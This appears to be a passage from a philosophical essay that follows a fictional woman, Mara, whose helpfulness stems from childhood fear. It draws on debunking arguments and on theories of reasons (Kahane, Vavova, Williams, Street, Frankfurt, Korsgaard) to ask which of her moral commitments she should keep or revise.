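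Mara can ask instead how reliably shouting teaches children the right rules. Frightened children tend to accept whatever rules the person shouting enforces, good or bad. So if that is why a rule feels right to her, the feeling is very weak evidence that the rule is right.

### Marx's skin and the tossed coin

Someone who rejects a claim just because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Someone has suggested that this led to his views on alienation. Even if it did, that would be an absurd reason to reject them. Marx gave reasons for his views, and a critic has to find something wrong with those reasons.

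But suppose someone decided what to believe by tossing a coin. Once she realises this, she can't reasonably go on holding the belief, because the toss gave her no reason to think it true. Having a cause doesn't by itself discredit a belief, since every belief has one. Nor does the fact that an accident helped to produce it. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, and nobody thinks this counts against relativity. However he came to physics, he had good reasons for the theory.

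Some causes of a belief are also grounds for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is a good reason for it. Mara also gives both a cause and a ground if she says she believes people should help each other because she has seen what happens when they don't, but she gives only a cause if she says she believes it "because Dad shouted".

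Kahane thinks the debunking argument works only if the off-track cause explains the belief so fully that it leaves no role for anything that would have led the person towards the truth. Fear might not explain Mara's belief that fully. A child who watches faces anxiously may notice sooner than other children how much being ignored hurts people, in which case her fear has only drawn her attention to a good reason. Or fear may have started the belief and good reasons sustained it since.

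Kahane warns against confusing such reasons with rationalisations, where the same off-track influence also shapes the person's arguments for the belief. Mara has often defended her rule about requests by saying that you never know what people are going through. If she would have said this about any request, including her cousin's fourth loan, she was probably rationalising.

A rationaliser can still come across a sound argument, and Kahane distinguishes between whether someone's belief *is* justified and whether it *could* be. But every argument eventually relies on something accepted without further argument. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone could argue that pain is bad without relying on the fact that it seems bad. If Mara's only support for a belief is that it seems true to her, and she finds out that it seems true only because she was afraid, she has no support left for it.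 Kahane adds that she would then have no particular reason to look for a new argument, because people usually look for further support when they already have some reason to think a belief is true.

### Judging the influence from outside

Mara's other beliefs have causes too, so she needs a way to tell which causes should worry her. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (roughly, between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is). Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although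 both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in this position could consider themselves lucky that their upbringing had inclined them towards what the evidence supports. Vavova thinks this is too relaxed. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though hypnotists don't affect where state capitals are.

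She imagines an experiment in which volunteers watch a video and then read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data so convincing that she buys her grandmother a puppy. She comes home to an email from the experimenters, who explain that half the volunteers saw subliminal images designed to make them read the data that way. They won't tell her which half she was in. She can't reassure herself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the half that saw no such images. The experimenter doesn't need to worry. Someone might have primed him too, but he has no reason to think so, whereas the volunteer knows there is a 50% chance that it happened to her.

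Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To judge this independently, they have to set aside the belief itself and the arguments for it. So Mara can't reason that refusing is wrong and that she was lucky to grow up in a home where she learned this. She has to ask whether her father's shouting was likely to give her true beliefs about refusing. It plainly wasn't, because he shouted just as loudly when she wouldn't lie to her teacher for him as when she wouldn't fetch his glasses. This is a better reason for doubt than the general thought that anyone's childhood might have misled them.

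When Mara asks the same question about "help people in serious need", she finds much less to worry about. Few of her father's requests involved a serious need, so his shouting is a less plausible source of this belief. Most people who grew up in quiet homes also accept this belief, while hardly any of them think one may never refuse anything.

According to Vavova, White thinks discoveries like Cohen's should worry us only because they draw attention to disagreement. This may be partly true of Mara, since one reason she doubts her rule about refusals is that people from quiet homes don't share it. But Vavova points out that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but everybody would still have reason to doubt. Likewise, if every father in Mara's town had shouted, she would have met no one who disagreed with her, but her belief would have been no better.

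White also worries that if people had to show independently that they were reliable before trusting their own judgement, they would doubt everything. Vavova agrees that this would be too much to ask. On her principle, people have to revise their beliefs only when they have a reason to think they are unreliable. Mara doesn't have to prove that she had a good moral education to go on believing that she should keep promises.

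### Doubting everything at once

On a bad evening Mara thinks that all her moral beliefs came from that house and that none of them is worth anything. May gives a reason to resist this. He thinks it is hard to show both that one factor is the main basis for a wide range of moral beliefs and that this factor is morally irrelevant. He sees the same difficulty in arguments that discredit people's motives.

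In a well-known experiment, people who had breathed in a foul smell judged incest more harshly than people who hadn't. The smell is irrelevant to whether incest is wrong, but May cites analyses of many such studies which suggest that disgust unrelated to what is being judged has a tiny effect on moral judgements, or none. Disgust at a corrupt politician can influence what people think of him, but they are usually reacting to his corruption, which is relevant to judging him.

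May replies similarly to arguments from evolution. Whether a moral belief helped our ancestors have more children has no bearing on whether it is true. But someone who thinks a hungry stranger should get some food is thinking about his hunger, not about descendants. His hunger is a good reason to feed him, even if evolution explains why people care about hunger.

The same dilemma arises for Mara's fear. Fear is a poor reason to believe anything about right and wrong, but it is unlikely to be the main source of all her moral beliefs, since her teachers, her friends and a broken wrist also shaped them. If she set all of those beliefs aside, she could not judge whether fear was a relevant influence. May argues that people who try to debunk all of morality face this problem, because they need some moral judgements of their own to argue that a factor is irrelevant.

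Looking after herself would not be a safe principle for Mara to fall back on either. Kahane discusses Roger Crisp, a philosopher who thinks we should be more confident that it is rational to care about our own interests than we are in more disputed principles. Kahane objects that evolution can explain this confidence too. He borrows a point from Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter that animals that care more about themselves tend to have more offspring, so we would probably feel this way whether or not we had any special reason to. If Mara accepts debunking arguments against concern for others, she has to consider them against self-concern too.

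May thinks that narrower debunking arguments can succeed. For example, it might turn out that most people object to harming pets but not to factory farming mainly because pets are cute. They would then have to reconsider, because cuteness makes no moral difference. (He isn't sure that this is the real explanation.)

Mara can look for similar inconsistencies in her own beliefs. She thinks it would be wrong to refuse another loan to her cousin, who sulks, but fine to refuse his sister, who needs the money more, always pays it back and never makes a fuss. Both are family, and she has promised neither of them anything. If the sulking is the only thing that favours the cousin, Mara has good reason to doubt that she owes him the loan, even without a theory of how her childhood shaped her beliefs.

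### When self-interest leads to the truth

Smyth (2023), in *When does self-interest distort moral belief?*, argues that self-interest doesn't always distort moral belief, though many philosophers assume it does. He describes a woman who has stayed with a violent partner for years, partly because she half-believes that a man has a right to control her. After a particularly bad attack, she is desperate to get away and flees. Once she is safe among friends, she realises that he has no right to do this to her. She reached that belief because she wanted to stop suffering, but it would be bizarre to call it unjustified. Smyth adds that she can know it without first deriving it from a principle about everyone's rights.

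Smyth also warns against confusing where a belief came from with what it is about. People can believe in equal rights for everyone because they were once angry about their own treatment, and he thinks many liberation movements began that way. Aristotle and the Confucian philosopher Mencius both connected acting rightly with living well, and a ban on self-interested influences would come close to assuming that they were wrong.

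Mara's belief in keeping promises may have a self-interested origin of this better kind. When she was eight, her father promised to take her to the sea, and she waited at the window in her swimming costume until it got dark. Because he had broken his promise to her, she decided that breaking promises was wrong. His shouting taught her only how he reacted when somebody refused him, but from this disappointment she learned what a broken promise does to a person who relies on it, which is a large part of what makes breaking one wrong.

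Smyth proposes that self-interest distorts a belief when the belief justifies an advantage over other people and the person holds it because of that same advantage. His examples include a chief executive who enjoys having a colossal fortune and, mainly for that reason, thinks he is entitled to it, and a customer who decides that a waitress deserves a loud telling-off because giving it would feel good.

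By this test, fear did not distort Mara's belief about refusals. A rule against refusing favours the people who make the requests. Believing in it gave Mara some peace that her brother, who argued back, did not get, but the rule doesn't imply that she deserves more peace than he does.

Smyth discusses a far graver case with the same structure. Because opposing slavery was so dangerous for them and their families, some enslaved people sincerely believed that it was just. He says self-interest did not distort this belief, because the belief justified the masters' advantages, not the safety the enslaved people gained by holding it.

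This is hard to accept. People under enough threat can come to believe in almost any arrangement, so the threat is off track in Kahane's sense no matter who benefits. Smyth partly addresses this problem in a footnote. On his account, the masters' belief was unjustified because they held it for their own advantage, and enslaved people often adopted it from them. He thinks it reasonable to suspect that an unjustified belief stays unjustified when one person passes it on to another.

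Mara's case fits the footnote well. Her father thought that his daughter should never refuse him, a belief that clearly benefited him. If she learned the rule from him, she adopted a belief he had no good grounds for. So Smyth gives her another reason to doubt her rule about refusals, but no reason to doubt what she learned at the window.

### Taking the feeling away

The invented numbers below show roughly how much Mara should change her mind. They are given as odds, so 4 to 1 in favour of a principle means an 80% chance that it is correct. A piece of evidence is worth 4 to 1 if Mara would be four times as likely to have it for a correct principle as for an incorrect one, and she then multiplies her odds by four.

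Suppose she starts with even odds that the principle "help people in serious need" is correct. She knows some arguments for it that don't depend on its feeling right. For example, serious need is very bad for the person in it, and a helper can often relieve it without giving up much. She thinks these arguments multiply the odds by 4. The principle also seems obvious to her, and she thinks this multiplies the odds by another 3. Her odds are then 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, which is a confidence of 12/13, or about 92%.

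Now she discovers that fear would have made the principle seem obvious whether or not it was correct. The feeling is therefore not evidence for the principle, so she removes the factor of 3. Her odds fall to 4 to 1 and her confidence to 80%.

She gives "never refuse a request" starting odds of 1 to 4, because it allows no exceptions and most rules about everyday life need some. She has no independent argument for it, but it feels overwhelmingly obvious, and she counts that feeling as evidence favoring the rule by 9 to 1. This raises her odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%. Without the feeling, they return to 1 to 4, or 20%.

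| | Help people in serious need | Never refuse a request |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Independent arguments | 4 to 1 | None |
| Felt obviousness | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Confidence, counting the feeling | 92% | 69% |
| Confidence, ignoring the feeling | 80% | 20% |

Mara used to think her rule about refusals was probably correct and now thinks it is probably wrong, but only because the debunking argument has returned her to the 20% confidence she started with. The argument hasn't disproved the rule. If she had started at 50%, her confidence would have fallen from 90% to 50%, and she would have been left with no opinion either way. To show that the rule is false, she needs an objection to the rule itself, such as the fact that two people can ask her for the same evening.

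The origin of a belief can count against it if the source is wrong more often than right. Her father may have shouted mostly about unreasonable demands, because he could get people to meet reasonable ones by explaining them. If that made an incorrect rule twice as likely as a correct one to end up feeling obvious to her, the odds that she should never refuse would fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Vavova allows for this, since she thinks how people should revise a belief depends on how the influence affected them.

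Fear may explain only part of the feeling. If the feeling still doubled the odds that each principle is true, Mara would be about 89% confident that she should help people in serious need and 33% confident that she should never refuse a request.

The most worrying figure is the 4 to 1 for the independent arguments. If Mara finds them convincing only because she likes their conclusion, she is counting the feeling twice. Kahane raises this problem for people who defend a moral intuition by appealing to the Categorical Imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. The principle can't support the intuition if people accept the principle only because it agrees with that intuition and others like it. If Mara's arguments are worth only 2 to 1, her confidence falls to 67%.

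She can check by finding out whether the arguments convince people who have never had trouble saying no. Thurow makes a related point about religion. He thinks a debunking argument is plausible against people who believe in God only because of the psychological processes that some scientists describe. But most believers also rely on arguments, and he concludes that their beliefs are not debunked.

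Mara should also be honest about which principle she would like to give up. Kant thought people tend to argue against strict duties and try to make them fit what they already want. Mara would save money and spend fewer mornings in hospital car parks if she stopped believing that she should help people in serious need.

### From "everyone is selfish" to "everyone should be"

There is also a more general argument that Mara's ethics is mistaken, which goes from psychological egoism to ethical egoism:

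1. People can act only for their own benefit.
2. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
3. So nobody ought to act for anything except their own benefit.
4. So everyone ought to do what is best for themselves.

Philosophers call step 2 "ought implies can", and most people accept something like it, since nobody has a duty to be in two places at once.

Step 1 is much too strong, and a discovery about one person doesn't support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches to altruism lists desires that are neither self-interested nor kind, such as wanting revenge or wanting space exploration to continue. Someone who leaves her savings to a telescope that will open after her death may well want the telescope for its own sake.

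But suppose that step 1 is true. Acting *for* one's own benefit is a matter of motive, so it follows at most that nobody has a duty to act from any other motive. People could still have a duty to help each other, because they can help for selfish reasons, as Mara may have done for years. On Kant's view, no act would have moral worth, since he gives it only to acts done from duty, but the neighbour would still have a claim to the lift. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Mill was both an egoist about motives and a utilitarian about morality. He wanted society to give self-interested people incentives to do what utilitarianism requires.

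People may still be able to help when helping would bring them nothing, not even relief, though an egoist might deny this. Someone who has the money to repay a debt but doesn't want to is still able to repay it. If not wanting to do something made people unable to do it, hardly anyone would ever have failed in a duty, since nobody has a duty to do what they can't.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 either. Being unable to do something can free a person from a duty, but it doesn't give her a duty to do something else. If floods close every road out of Mara's village except one, she has no duty to take the closed roads, but the floods don't oblige her to take the open one, since she can stay at home.

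Even people who always try to benefit themselves can be bad at it. Under ethical egoism, a person should do what is actually best for her, which may not be what she hopes will protect her. Mara's fear has spared her many awkward conversations, but because of it she has also lost money, free time and perhaps the trust of a friend who writes novels. An ethical egoist would therefore have told her to start refusing people years ago.

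## If reasons depend on what one cares about

Mara asks her brother why she should go on helping people if she never cared about them. He says that their neighbour needs a doctor however Mara feels about it. Moral realists, who think that moral truths hold whatever anyone wants, would accept that answer. For them, her fear may be evidence, of the kind used in debunking arguments, that she is a poor judge of what she ought to do, but it can't change what she ought to do.

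Other philosophers think that a person's reasons come from her own desires or values. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, says that rain gives him a reason to carry an umbrella insofar as he wants to keep dry. If reasons to help people work the same way, Mara may have discovered that she lacks a reason she thought she had, like a woman who has carried an umbrella for years and then finds that she enjoys getting wet.

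### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* gives the best-known argument that all reasons depend on what one cares about. A person has an internal reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her motives. An external reason would be one she had regardless of her motives. Williams thinks claims about external reasons are false or confused.

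He calls everything that can motivate a person her motivational set. It contains desires, but also loyalties, long-term projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to judge things good or bad. Mara's set contains her dread of displeased faces, her fondness for her oldest friend and her contempt for drivers who pass a breakdown without stopping.

Piper objects that nothing in such a set can be truly unselfish. Someone who acts on a desire to help a stranger expects to satisfy a desire of her own, and Piper counts that satisfaction as a personal gain. But as Butler pointed out, a desire isn't selfish just because it is one's own.

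A person can also have reasons she hasn't noticed. In a later statement of the view, Williams said that she has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from the motives she already has. Such a route can pass through several kinds of thinking:

- **Correcting a false belief.** A man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle in front of him contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he hasn't.
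- **Fitting aims together.** Someone may see that she can do two things she wants if she does them in the right order, or decide which matters more if she can't do both.
- **Making an aim specific.** Someone who wants an entertaining evening still has to work out what would make it one.
- **Using the imagination.** A vivid sense of what an outcome would be like can create a desire for it or destroy one.

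Williams accepts that this leaves the boundary of sound deliberation vague. For Mara, imagination matters most. If she pictures her neighbour at a bus stop with chest pains, she may find she wants the neighbour not to be there, whether or not the neighbour is cross.

Williams argues that there are no external reasons, using the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If this were a reason for Owen, Williams says, he would have to be able to act on it, so it would have to be able to motivate him. He would also have to acquire the motive by deliberating correctly, since a rousing speech could make him enlist without showing that he had any reason to. But on Williams's account, deliberation starts from motives a person already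 has. So if deliberation could lead Owen to enlist, he had an internal reason all along, and if it couldn't, his family are wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how Williams's argument is supposed to work, and Finlay suggests in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that many have misunderstood it. Whichever reading is right, a realist will resist its account of deliberation. A realist may argue that seeing someone in pain is enough to show a person that she should help, and that if she feels no pull towards helping, her thinking is at fault. Williams replies that we can call such a person cruel or selfish, but that calling her irrational is bluff.

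On this view, if dread were the only motive that helping served, Mara would have had no reason to ring her neighbour back after the cancelled lift. Her discovery falls well short of establishing that unpleasant conclusion. She has evidence about which motives moved her, but very little evidence that nothing else she cares about could have moved her if she had stopped to think.

Her dread is also a weaker source of reasons than it seems. If she dreads refusing a colleague because she expects him to shout, and he never would, she is in the same position as the man with the petrol. She may still have some reason to say yes, because refusing would make her miserable for an hour. And if her unconscious motive for agreeing to things is to quiet her father, this might explain what she does without giving her any reason to do it, because swapping shifts with a colleague does nothing to quiet him.

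### Street on what a person judges to be a reason

The philosopher Sharon Street also thinks that reasons depend on the person, but she starts from judgements about reasons instead of motives in general. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she argues that a judgement that something is a reason is true for a person if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons, given the facts. She calls the view constructivism because it holds that reasons exist only because people value things, so judgements about reasons don't describe something that was already there.

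This helps Mara, because being frightened of something is different from judging that it matters. A man can be terrified of moths without thinking he has any reason to avoid them. Likewise, Mara's dread is not part of the standpoint from which she should test her principles, unless she also thinks that other people's bad moods are worth preventing whatever the sacrifice. Her judgement that a neighbour's illness is a reason to help does belong to that standpoint, even if fear has been her only motive for helping.

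From that standpoint she can criticise some of her beliefs, such as the belief that her cousin's sulking is a reason to lend him money. If he sulked to get a loan from her brother, she would say at once that nobody should profit from sulking. She can't keep both judgements, and the rest of her values support the second.

Coherence alone doesn't guarantee a decent result. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above all else, would have most reason to torture them. Many philosophers think this refutes her view. The implication is certainly hard to accept, but it doesn't affect Mara, who has never valued anything of the kind. She still has reason to help because her other values support helping.

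### Lewis on wanting to want

David Lewis's 1989 symposium paper, *Dispositional theories of value*, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't, so he desires it without valuing it. Lewis thinks the conditions for valuing something are ideal when people have imagined as fully as possible what it would be like.

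On this account, Mara can value her neighbour's welfare without wanting it much. She wishes she had spent that hour worrying about the appointment, and wishing one had wanted something is close to what Lewis means by valuing it. When she imagines always wanting to say yes to everyone, she is appalled. If other people would feel the same after imagining it, never refusing a request is not a value, however strongly she feels driven to live by it.

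The definition needs qualifying, because a person can want to want something for an ulterior reason. A man may wish he loved opera only because his employer loves it and he hopes to be promoted. He wants to want to go, but it would be odd to say that he values opera. Mara likewise has to ask whether she wants to care about her neighbour for the neighbour's sake or because caring people are popular.

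Lewis's definition also refers to what *we* would value, so kindness could still be a value even if Mara had no desire for it. He allowed that different people might value different things even under ideal conditions, and that values would then be relative. He was defining value, so a conclusion about reasons needs the further premise that people have reason to pursue what is valuable.

Michael Smith's paper in the same symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*, starts from a puzzle. It seems that moral judgements express beliefs, that judging an act right necessarily gives a person some motive to do it, and that motives consist partly of desires. These claims are hard to hold together because a belief doesn't seem to bring a desire with it. If the second claim is true, Mara's sincere judgement that she should help the neighbour already gives her a motive to help, though perhaps a weak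 one. Critics of that claim think someone could sincerely judge an act right and have no motive to do it.

### Frankfurt on caring

Frankfurt denies that a desire by itself gives a person a reason to act. He says it gives her the problem of whether to accept the desire as her own. He imagines a loving father who has a sudden impulse to shoot his son. In Frankfurt's view, the father has no reason at all to fire, not even a weak one outweighed by stronger reasons, because he rejects the impulse completely.

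Mara can reject her dread in the same way. It may still make her say yes, but she would no longer count the relief as a reason to. Frankfurt thinks people become responsible for their characters by identifying with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused those attitudes, so it doesn't matter that Mara's childhood gave her the dread and perhaps some of her concern for others. He also thinks weary resignation is enough for acceptance. If Mara resigns herself to being someone who avoids scenes, then avoiding them becomes one of her real goals.

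A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and takes steps to revive the desire if it fades. This takes more than accepting a desire. Someone may be happy to flick a crumb off the table, but she wouldn't mind if the wish to do it disappeared. By this standard, Mara cares about her neighbour if she writes the next appointment on the kitchen calendar because she knows she will stop thinking about it once nobody is cross, even if she doesn't feel much while she writes it.

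Of these philosophers' views, Frankfurt's makes Mara's reason to help the least secure. He thinks that nothing, including morality, is important to a person unless it makes a difference to something she actually cares about, and that she can't start caring just by deciding to. If Mara looked hard and found that she cared about nobody, and about nothing that helping people would serve, he would have no argument for helping to offer her.

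### Whether dismay is enough

But Mara is upset by what she found, and someone who cared about nobody would hardly mind. Hume described a person who notices that he lacks a virtuous motive, hates himself for it, and does the right thing anyway from a sense of duty. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, uses this passage to show that Hume's theory has room for duty as well as natural kindness. Mara could keep her commitment in the same way. Her wish to be someone who cares is a motive, so Williams can count it in her motivational set. For Street it expresses a judgement about what matters, and for Lewis it is very close to valuing itself. Frankfurt would ask whether she does anything to sustain the wish.

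Mara wants to be someone who cares about her neighbour. She can become that person only by coming to want things for her neighbour, much as a man who wants to be a good father has to take an interest in his children. Her motive is therefore less self-absorbed than it may seem, even though it is a wish about her own character.

More worryingly, Mara's dismay may be more of the same fear. As Korsgaard explains, Hume thought that feelings are contagious, especially other people's feelings about us. A crook who has hidden his crimes perfectly may still loathe himself because he knows how others would see him. Perhaps Mara imagines how her neighbour would look at her if the neighbour knew about the relief, and has come to share that disapproval before anyone has expressed it.

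She can test this by imagining two ways of getting rid of the dismay:

1. She takes a pill that removes it and leaves her other motives as they are.
2. Everyone she knows becomes permanently convinced that she is kind.

If Mara would gladly take the pill, she wants to stop feeling bad. If the second would settle her, she was worried about her reputation. But if she is reluctant to take the pill because the neighbour would still have no lift and she would no longer mind, part of her dismay is about the neighbour.

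These choices are only imagined, and Mara has been wrong about herself before, so what she did after the discovery is better evidence. If she told six friends how dreadful she felt and let them reassure her, that looks like the old habit, whereas quietly asking the neighbour when her next appointment was suggests concern for the neighbour.

The result is likely to be mixed. People can learn a feeling from others without fearing them, as when a child learns from her mother to dislike litter. But the part of Mara's dismay that is fear can't support her commitment for long. Fear of being a cold person gives her a reason to help only while helping relieves the fear, and looking warm might relieve it just as well.

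### Korsgaard's test

Korsgaard thinks the question of what to do arises because people can step back from their own impulses. When Mara notices a strong pull to say yes, she can ask whether it gives her a reason to say yes. Under Korsgaard's test of reflective endorsement, it does if she can still endorse acting on it after thinking it through.

Knowing where a feeling came from can make a person stop seeing it as a good reason to act. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will leaving everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend the money on beer and comic books. She would hate herself for destroying the later will. But she has read Hume, and believes she disapproves of such acts only because they usually undermine the system of justice. She is sure this one wouldn't, because nobody will ever know. She may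 still feel too guilty to do it, but she no longer thinks the guilt is a good reason not to, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

Mara is in much the same position when she feels guilty about refusing a fourth loan. Knowing that the guilt comes from her father's shouting gives her no reason to respect it. She still disapproves of broken promises after tracing that disapproval to its source, because remembering the day at the window reminds her what is wrong with breaking one.

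Korsgaard also takes a more exact test from Kant. A maxim states what a person will do and for what purpose, and a good maxim is one that she could will as a law. Korsgaard uses Plato's example of someone holding a friend's weapon. It is wrong for him to keep it because he wants it, but right to keep it because the friend has gone mad and may hurt someone. It is also fine for him to keep his own weapon because he wants it. So whether a maxim is good depends on how the act and the purpose fit together, not on either one alone.

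"I will keep my word because someone is relying on it" easily passes the test of whether everyone could act on it. Mara's habit of promising things just to end an awkward conversation, which she has hardly noticed, does less well. If everybody did that, promises would no longer reassure anyone, and she couldn't end a conversation by making one.

Mara's rule, "I will agree to whatever anyone asks, so that nobody is cross with me", fails. Her cousin could ask her for a loan while his sister asked her not to give him one, and she could not agree to both. And if nobody could ever refuse, asking people to do things would be no different from ordering them to. Many of the favours she did under this rule would pass if she did them for a different purpose, such as driving the neighbour because the neighbour has to see a doctor.

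How much this test can establish depends on whom the law has to cover. Korsgaard admits that an egoist could live by a law that covered only his own interests, so she argues further that people can't act without reasons, and that they get reasons from some idea of who they are, such as a friend or a citizen. They need such an idea because they are human, so anyone who acts must value her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that she must value other people's humanity too. If Korsgaard is right, Mara still has her reason to help even if she finds no concern for others in herself.

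The last step is the hardest, because an egoist might grant that his neighbour's humanity gives the neighbour reasons but deny that it gives him any. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone can't persuade him, but she argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private to one person. Street thinks no such argument can work, because nothing substantive about morality follows merely from making judgements about reasons. Mara would be unwise to rest her ethics on the outcome of that dispute, and she doesn't need to, because so much else in her supports helping.

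### Values that survive their history

Korsgaard remarks that if people came to believe Mandeville's story, in which politicians invented virtue to control them, they would lose their commitment to virtue. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams describes a value whose origin doesn't undermine it. He imagines a small, simple society whose members depend on one another for information. Someone on a hill can see that the river is rising, and the people below can't. They need her to look carefully and say what she really thinks.

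Sometimes, though, a lie would suit her better. If people valued honesty only when it was useful to them, they would lie on those occasions, and nobody could rely on anybody. So honesty lets people rely on one another only if they value it for its own sake. Williams adds that they must also be able to make sense of valuing it this way, by connecting honesty with other things they value, such as trust.

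Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, notes how surprising it is that Williams, a leading critic of utilitarianism, defends the intrinsic value of truth by pointing to its usefulness. But this usefulness depends on people not thinking about it each time they speak. Someone who learns this history can go on telling the truth for its own sake and understand why it is good that she does.

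Promise-keeping has the same structure. People need to make plans that depend on what others will do next week, and they can't if everyone reconsiders each promise when the day comes. Any society would therefore need people who treat their word as binding, and that need supports Mara's commitment however she came to it.

Her rule about requests, by contrast, served only to keep one man quiet. It may well have been sensible for a six-year-old who couldn't leave, but now that she lives elsewhere, it no longer serves that purpose. She also can't easily connect it with her other values, since following it has led her to lie to a friend about his novel.

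In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan examines a stricter test that Williams used elsewhere for what he called, after Nietzsche, "shameful" histories. To vindicate a change of outlook, one must show that people who held the old outlook would also have had reason to see the change as an improvement. Srinivasan objects that Williams applied this test unevenly, comparing modern science only with its close predecessors but requiring modern ethics to satisfy every rival, including defenders of the old aristocratic order. Mara should not accept the harsher version he applied to ethics. Her father would never have agreed that she may refuse him, but she learns more from this about him than about whether she may refuse. It is enough that at fourteen, when she hated lying to her teacher for him, she already had reason to welcome the change.

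### What Mara should do on each view

| View | Does a fear-driven helper keep her reason to help? | What Mara should do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes, if helping is right | Examine the arguments for each principle |
| Williams | Yes, if sound deliberation from any of her motives leads to helping | Imagine the other person's situation, and correct false beliefs about what happens when she refuses |
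| Street | Yes, if her other judgements about reasons support it | Find the judgements that conflict and give up the ones the rest don't support |
| Lewis | Helping remains a value if people would want to want it under ideal conditions | Ask which desires she would want after imagining life with them |
| Frankfurt | Only if she cares about people, or about something that helping serves | Find out what she cares about, and decide whether to reject the dread |
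| Korsgaard | Yes, because anyone who acts must value humanity | Ask of each motive whether she could will acting on it as a law |

For someone with Mara's values, all six support keeping promises and helping people in serious need. None supports agreeing to every request, though Williams would allow that her dread sometimes gives her a small reason to say yes. They differ most over someone who cares about nobody and isn't troubled to discover this. Williams would call that person selfish but not irrational, while Korsgaard would say the person had overlooked something she was already committed to. Mara is probably not such a person, since her shame at one moment of relief led her to go back through two months of favours.

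## Deciding which commitments to revise

On Monday Mara's cousin will probably ring about a fourth loan. Mara's confidence in "never refuse a request" has fallen to about 20%, but she can't live by the opposite rule either, and there are some requests she shouldn't refuse. She also has three other principles to look at. Even a principle with good reasons behind it may need different wording, or Mara may have been following it in a way those reasons don't support.

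She can take each of the four through the same steps:

1. State the commitment as she actually follows it, including the exceptions she makes.
2. Ask what supports it apart from the fear.
3. Ask whom it serves and whom it leaves out, remembering that she might be one of the people it leaves out.
4. Keep it, narrow it, drop it, or add something it lacks.

The first step is for a person to identify the principles she acts on, including the exceptions she makes. She may think she already knows them, but she knows the version she would tell a friend, which leaves out exceptions that may come from fear.

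### Keeping a commitment for better reasons

Mara has a good reason to keep her promises whether or not she is afraid of the people she makes them to, because they make plans around what she says she will do. But the promises she made last year suggest that fear affects which ones she keeps. She kept the ones to her manager, her cousin and two friends who would have said something if she hadn't. She also promised a retired teacher, who is much too polite to mention it, that she would visit in the spring, and by October she still hasn't gone.

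So she has been following the commitment "keep promises to people who will bring them up", which nothing supports. She should keep the principle of honoring promises and apply it to people who won't mention them as well.

In section 201 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche calls fear the mother of morality. He argues that a community with enemies honours boldness, cunning and the desire to rule because it needs them. Once the community is safe, its members have only each other to fear, so they call those traits immoral and praise modest, submissive people.

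Nietzsche gives little historical evidence for this. Even if he was right, it wouldn't count equally against every rule. Robbery is a real harm, so there are good reasons to ban it even if the ban grew out of fear of robbers. The reasons for a rule that only prevents a colleague from sulking are much weaker, because a sulk is a much smaller harm.

In section 103 of *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche separates two ways of denying morality. One is to deny that people act from the moral motives they claim to have, and the other is to deny that moral judgements rest on truths. He holds the second view, though he allows that suspicion about motives is often justified. He still thinks only a fool would deny that people should do many of the acts called moral and avoid many called immoral, but he wants them to do so for different reasons than they have so far.

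Mara doubts her motives and one or two of her principles, which is far less than Nietzsche doubted. She can visit the teacher simply because the teacher is expecting her.

### Whether she may say no

In practice, Mara's rule is to agree to any request if the person asking would mind a refusal. If that person is in serious need, her principle about serious need already applies. For other requests, she has the ordinary reasons to be obliging, which a busy evening can outweigh. The rule mainly benefits people who sulk when refused, and it most obviously neglects Mara herself.

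This last point may matter even if she gives up only her own evenings and wrongs nobody else. Hill grants that it sounds absurd to say that someone violated her own rights or owes herself a debt of gratitude. But he has some sympathy for the unfashionable idea that people have duties to themselves, and he thinks a duty not to be servile would be a prominent one.

The online discussion *How would you respond to the deferential wife scenario?* quotes Thomas Hill's description of a wife who is devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants. She moves to a new city for his job and treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form interests of her own, and she counts any she does form as less important than his.

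Hill's argument against this attitude draws on Kant's remarks about respect for the moral law. If morality gives everyone the same basic standing, a person who respects morality has to take that standing seriously in everyone, including herself. If she treats her own claims as counting for less, she has misunderstood morality even if nobody else suffers, and she is making the same mistake about herself that a swindler makes about his victims.

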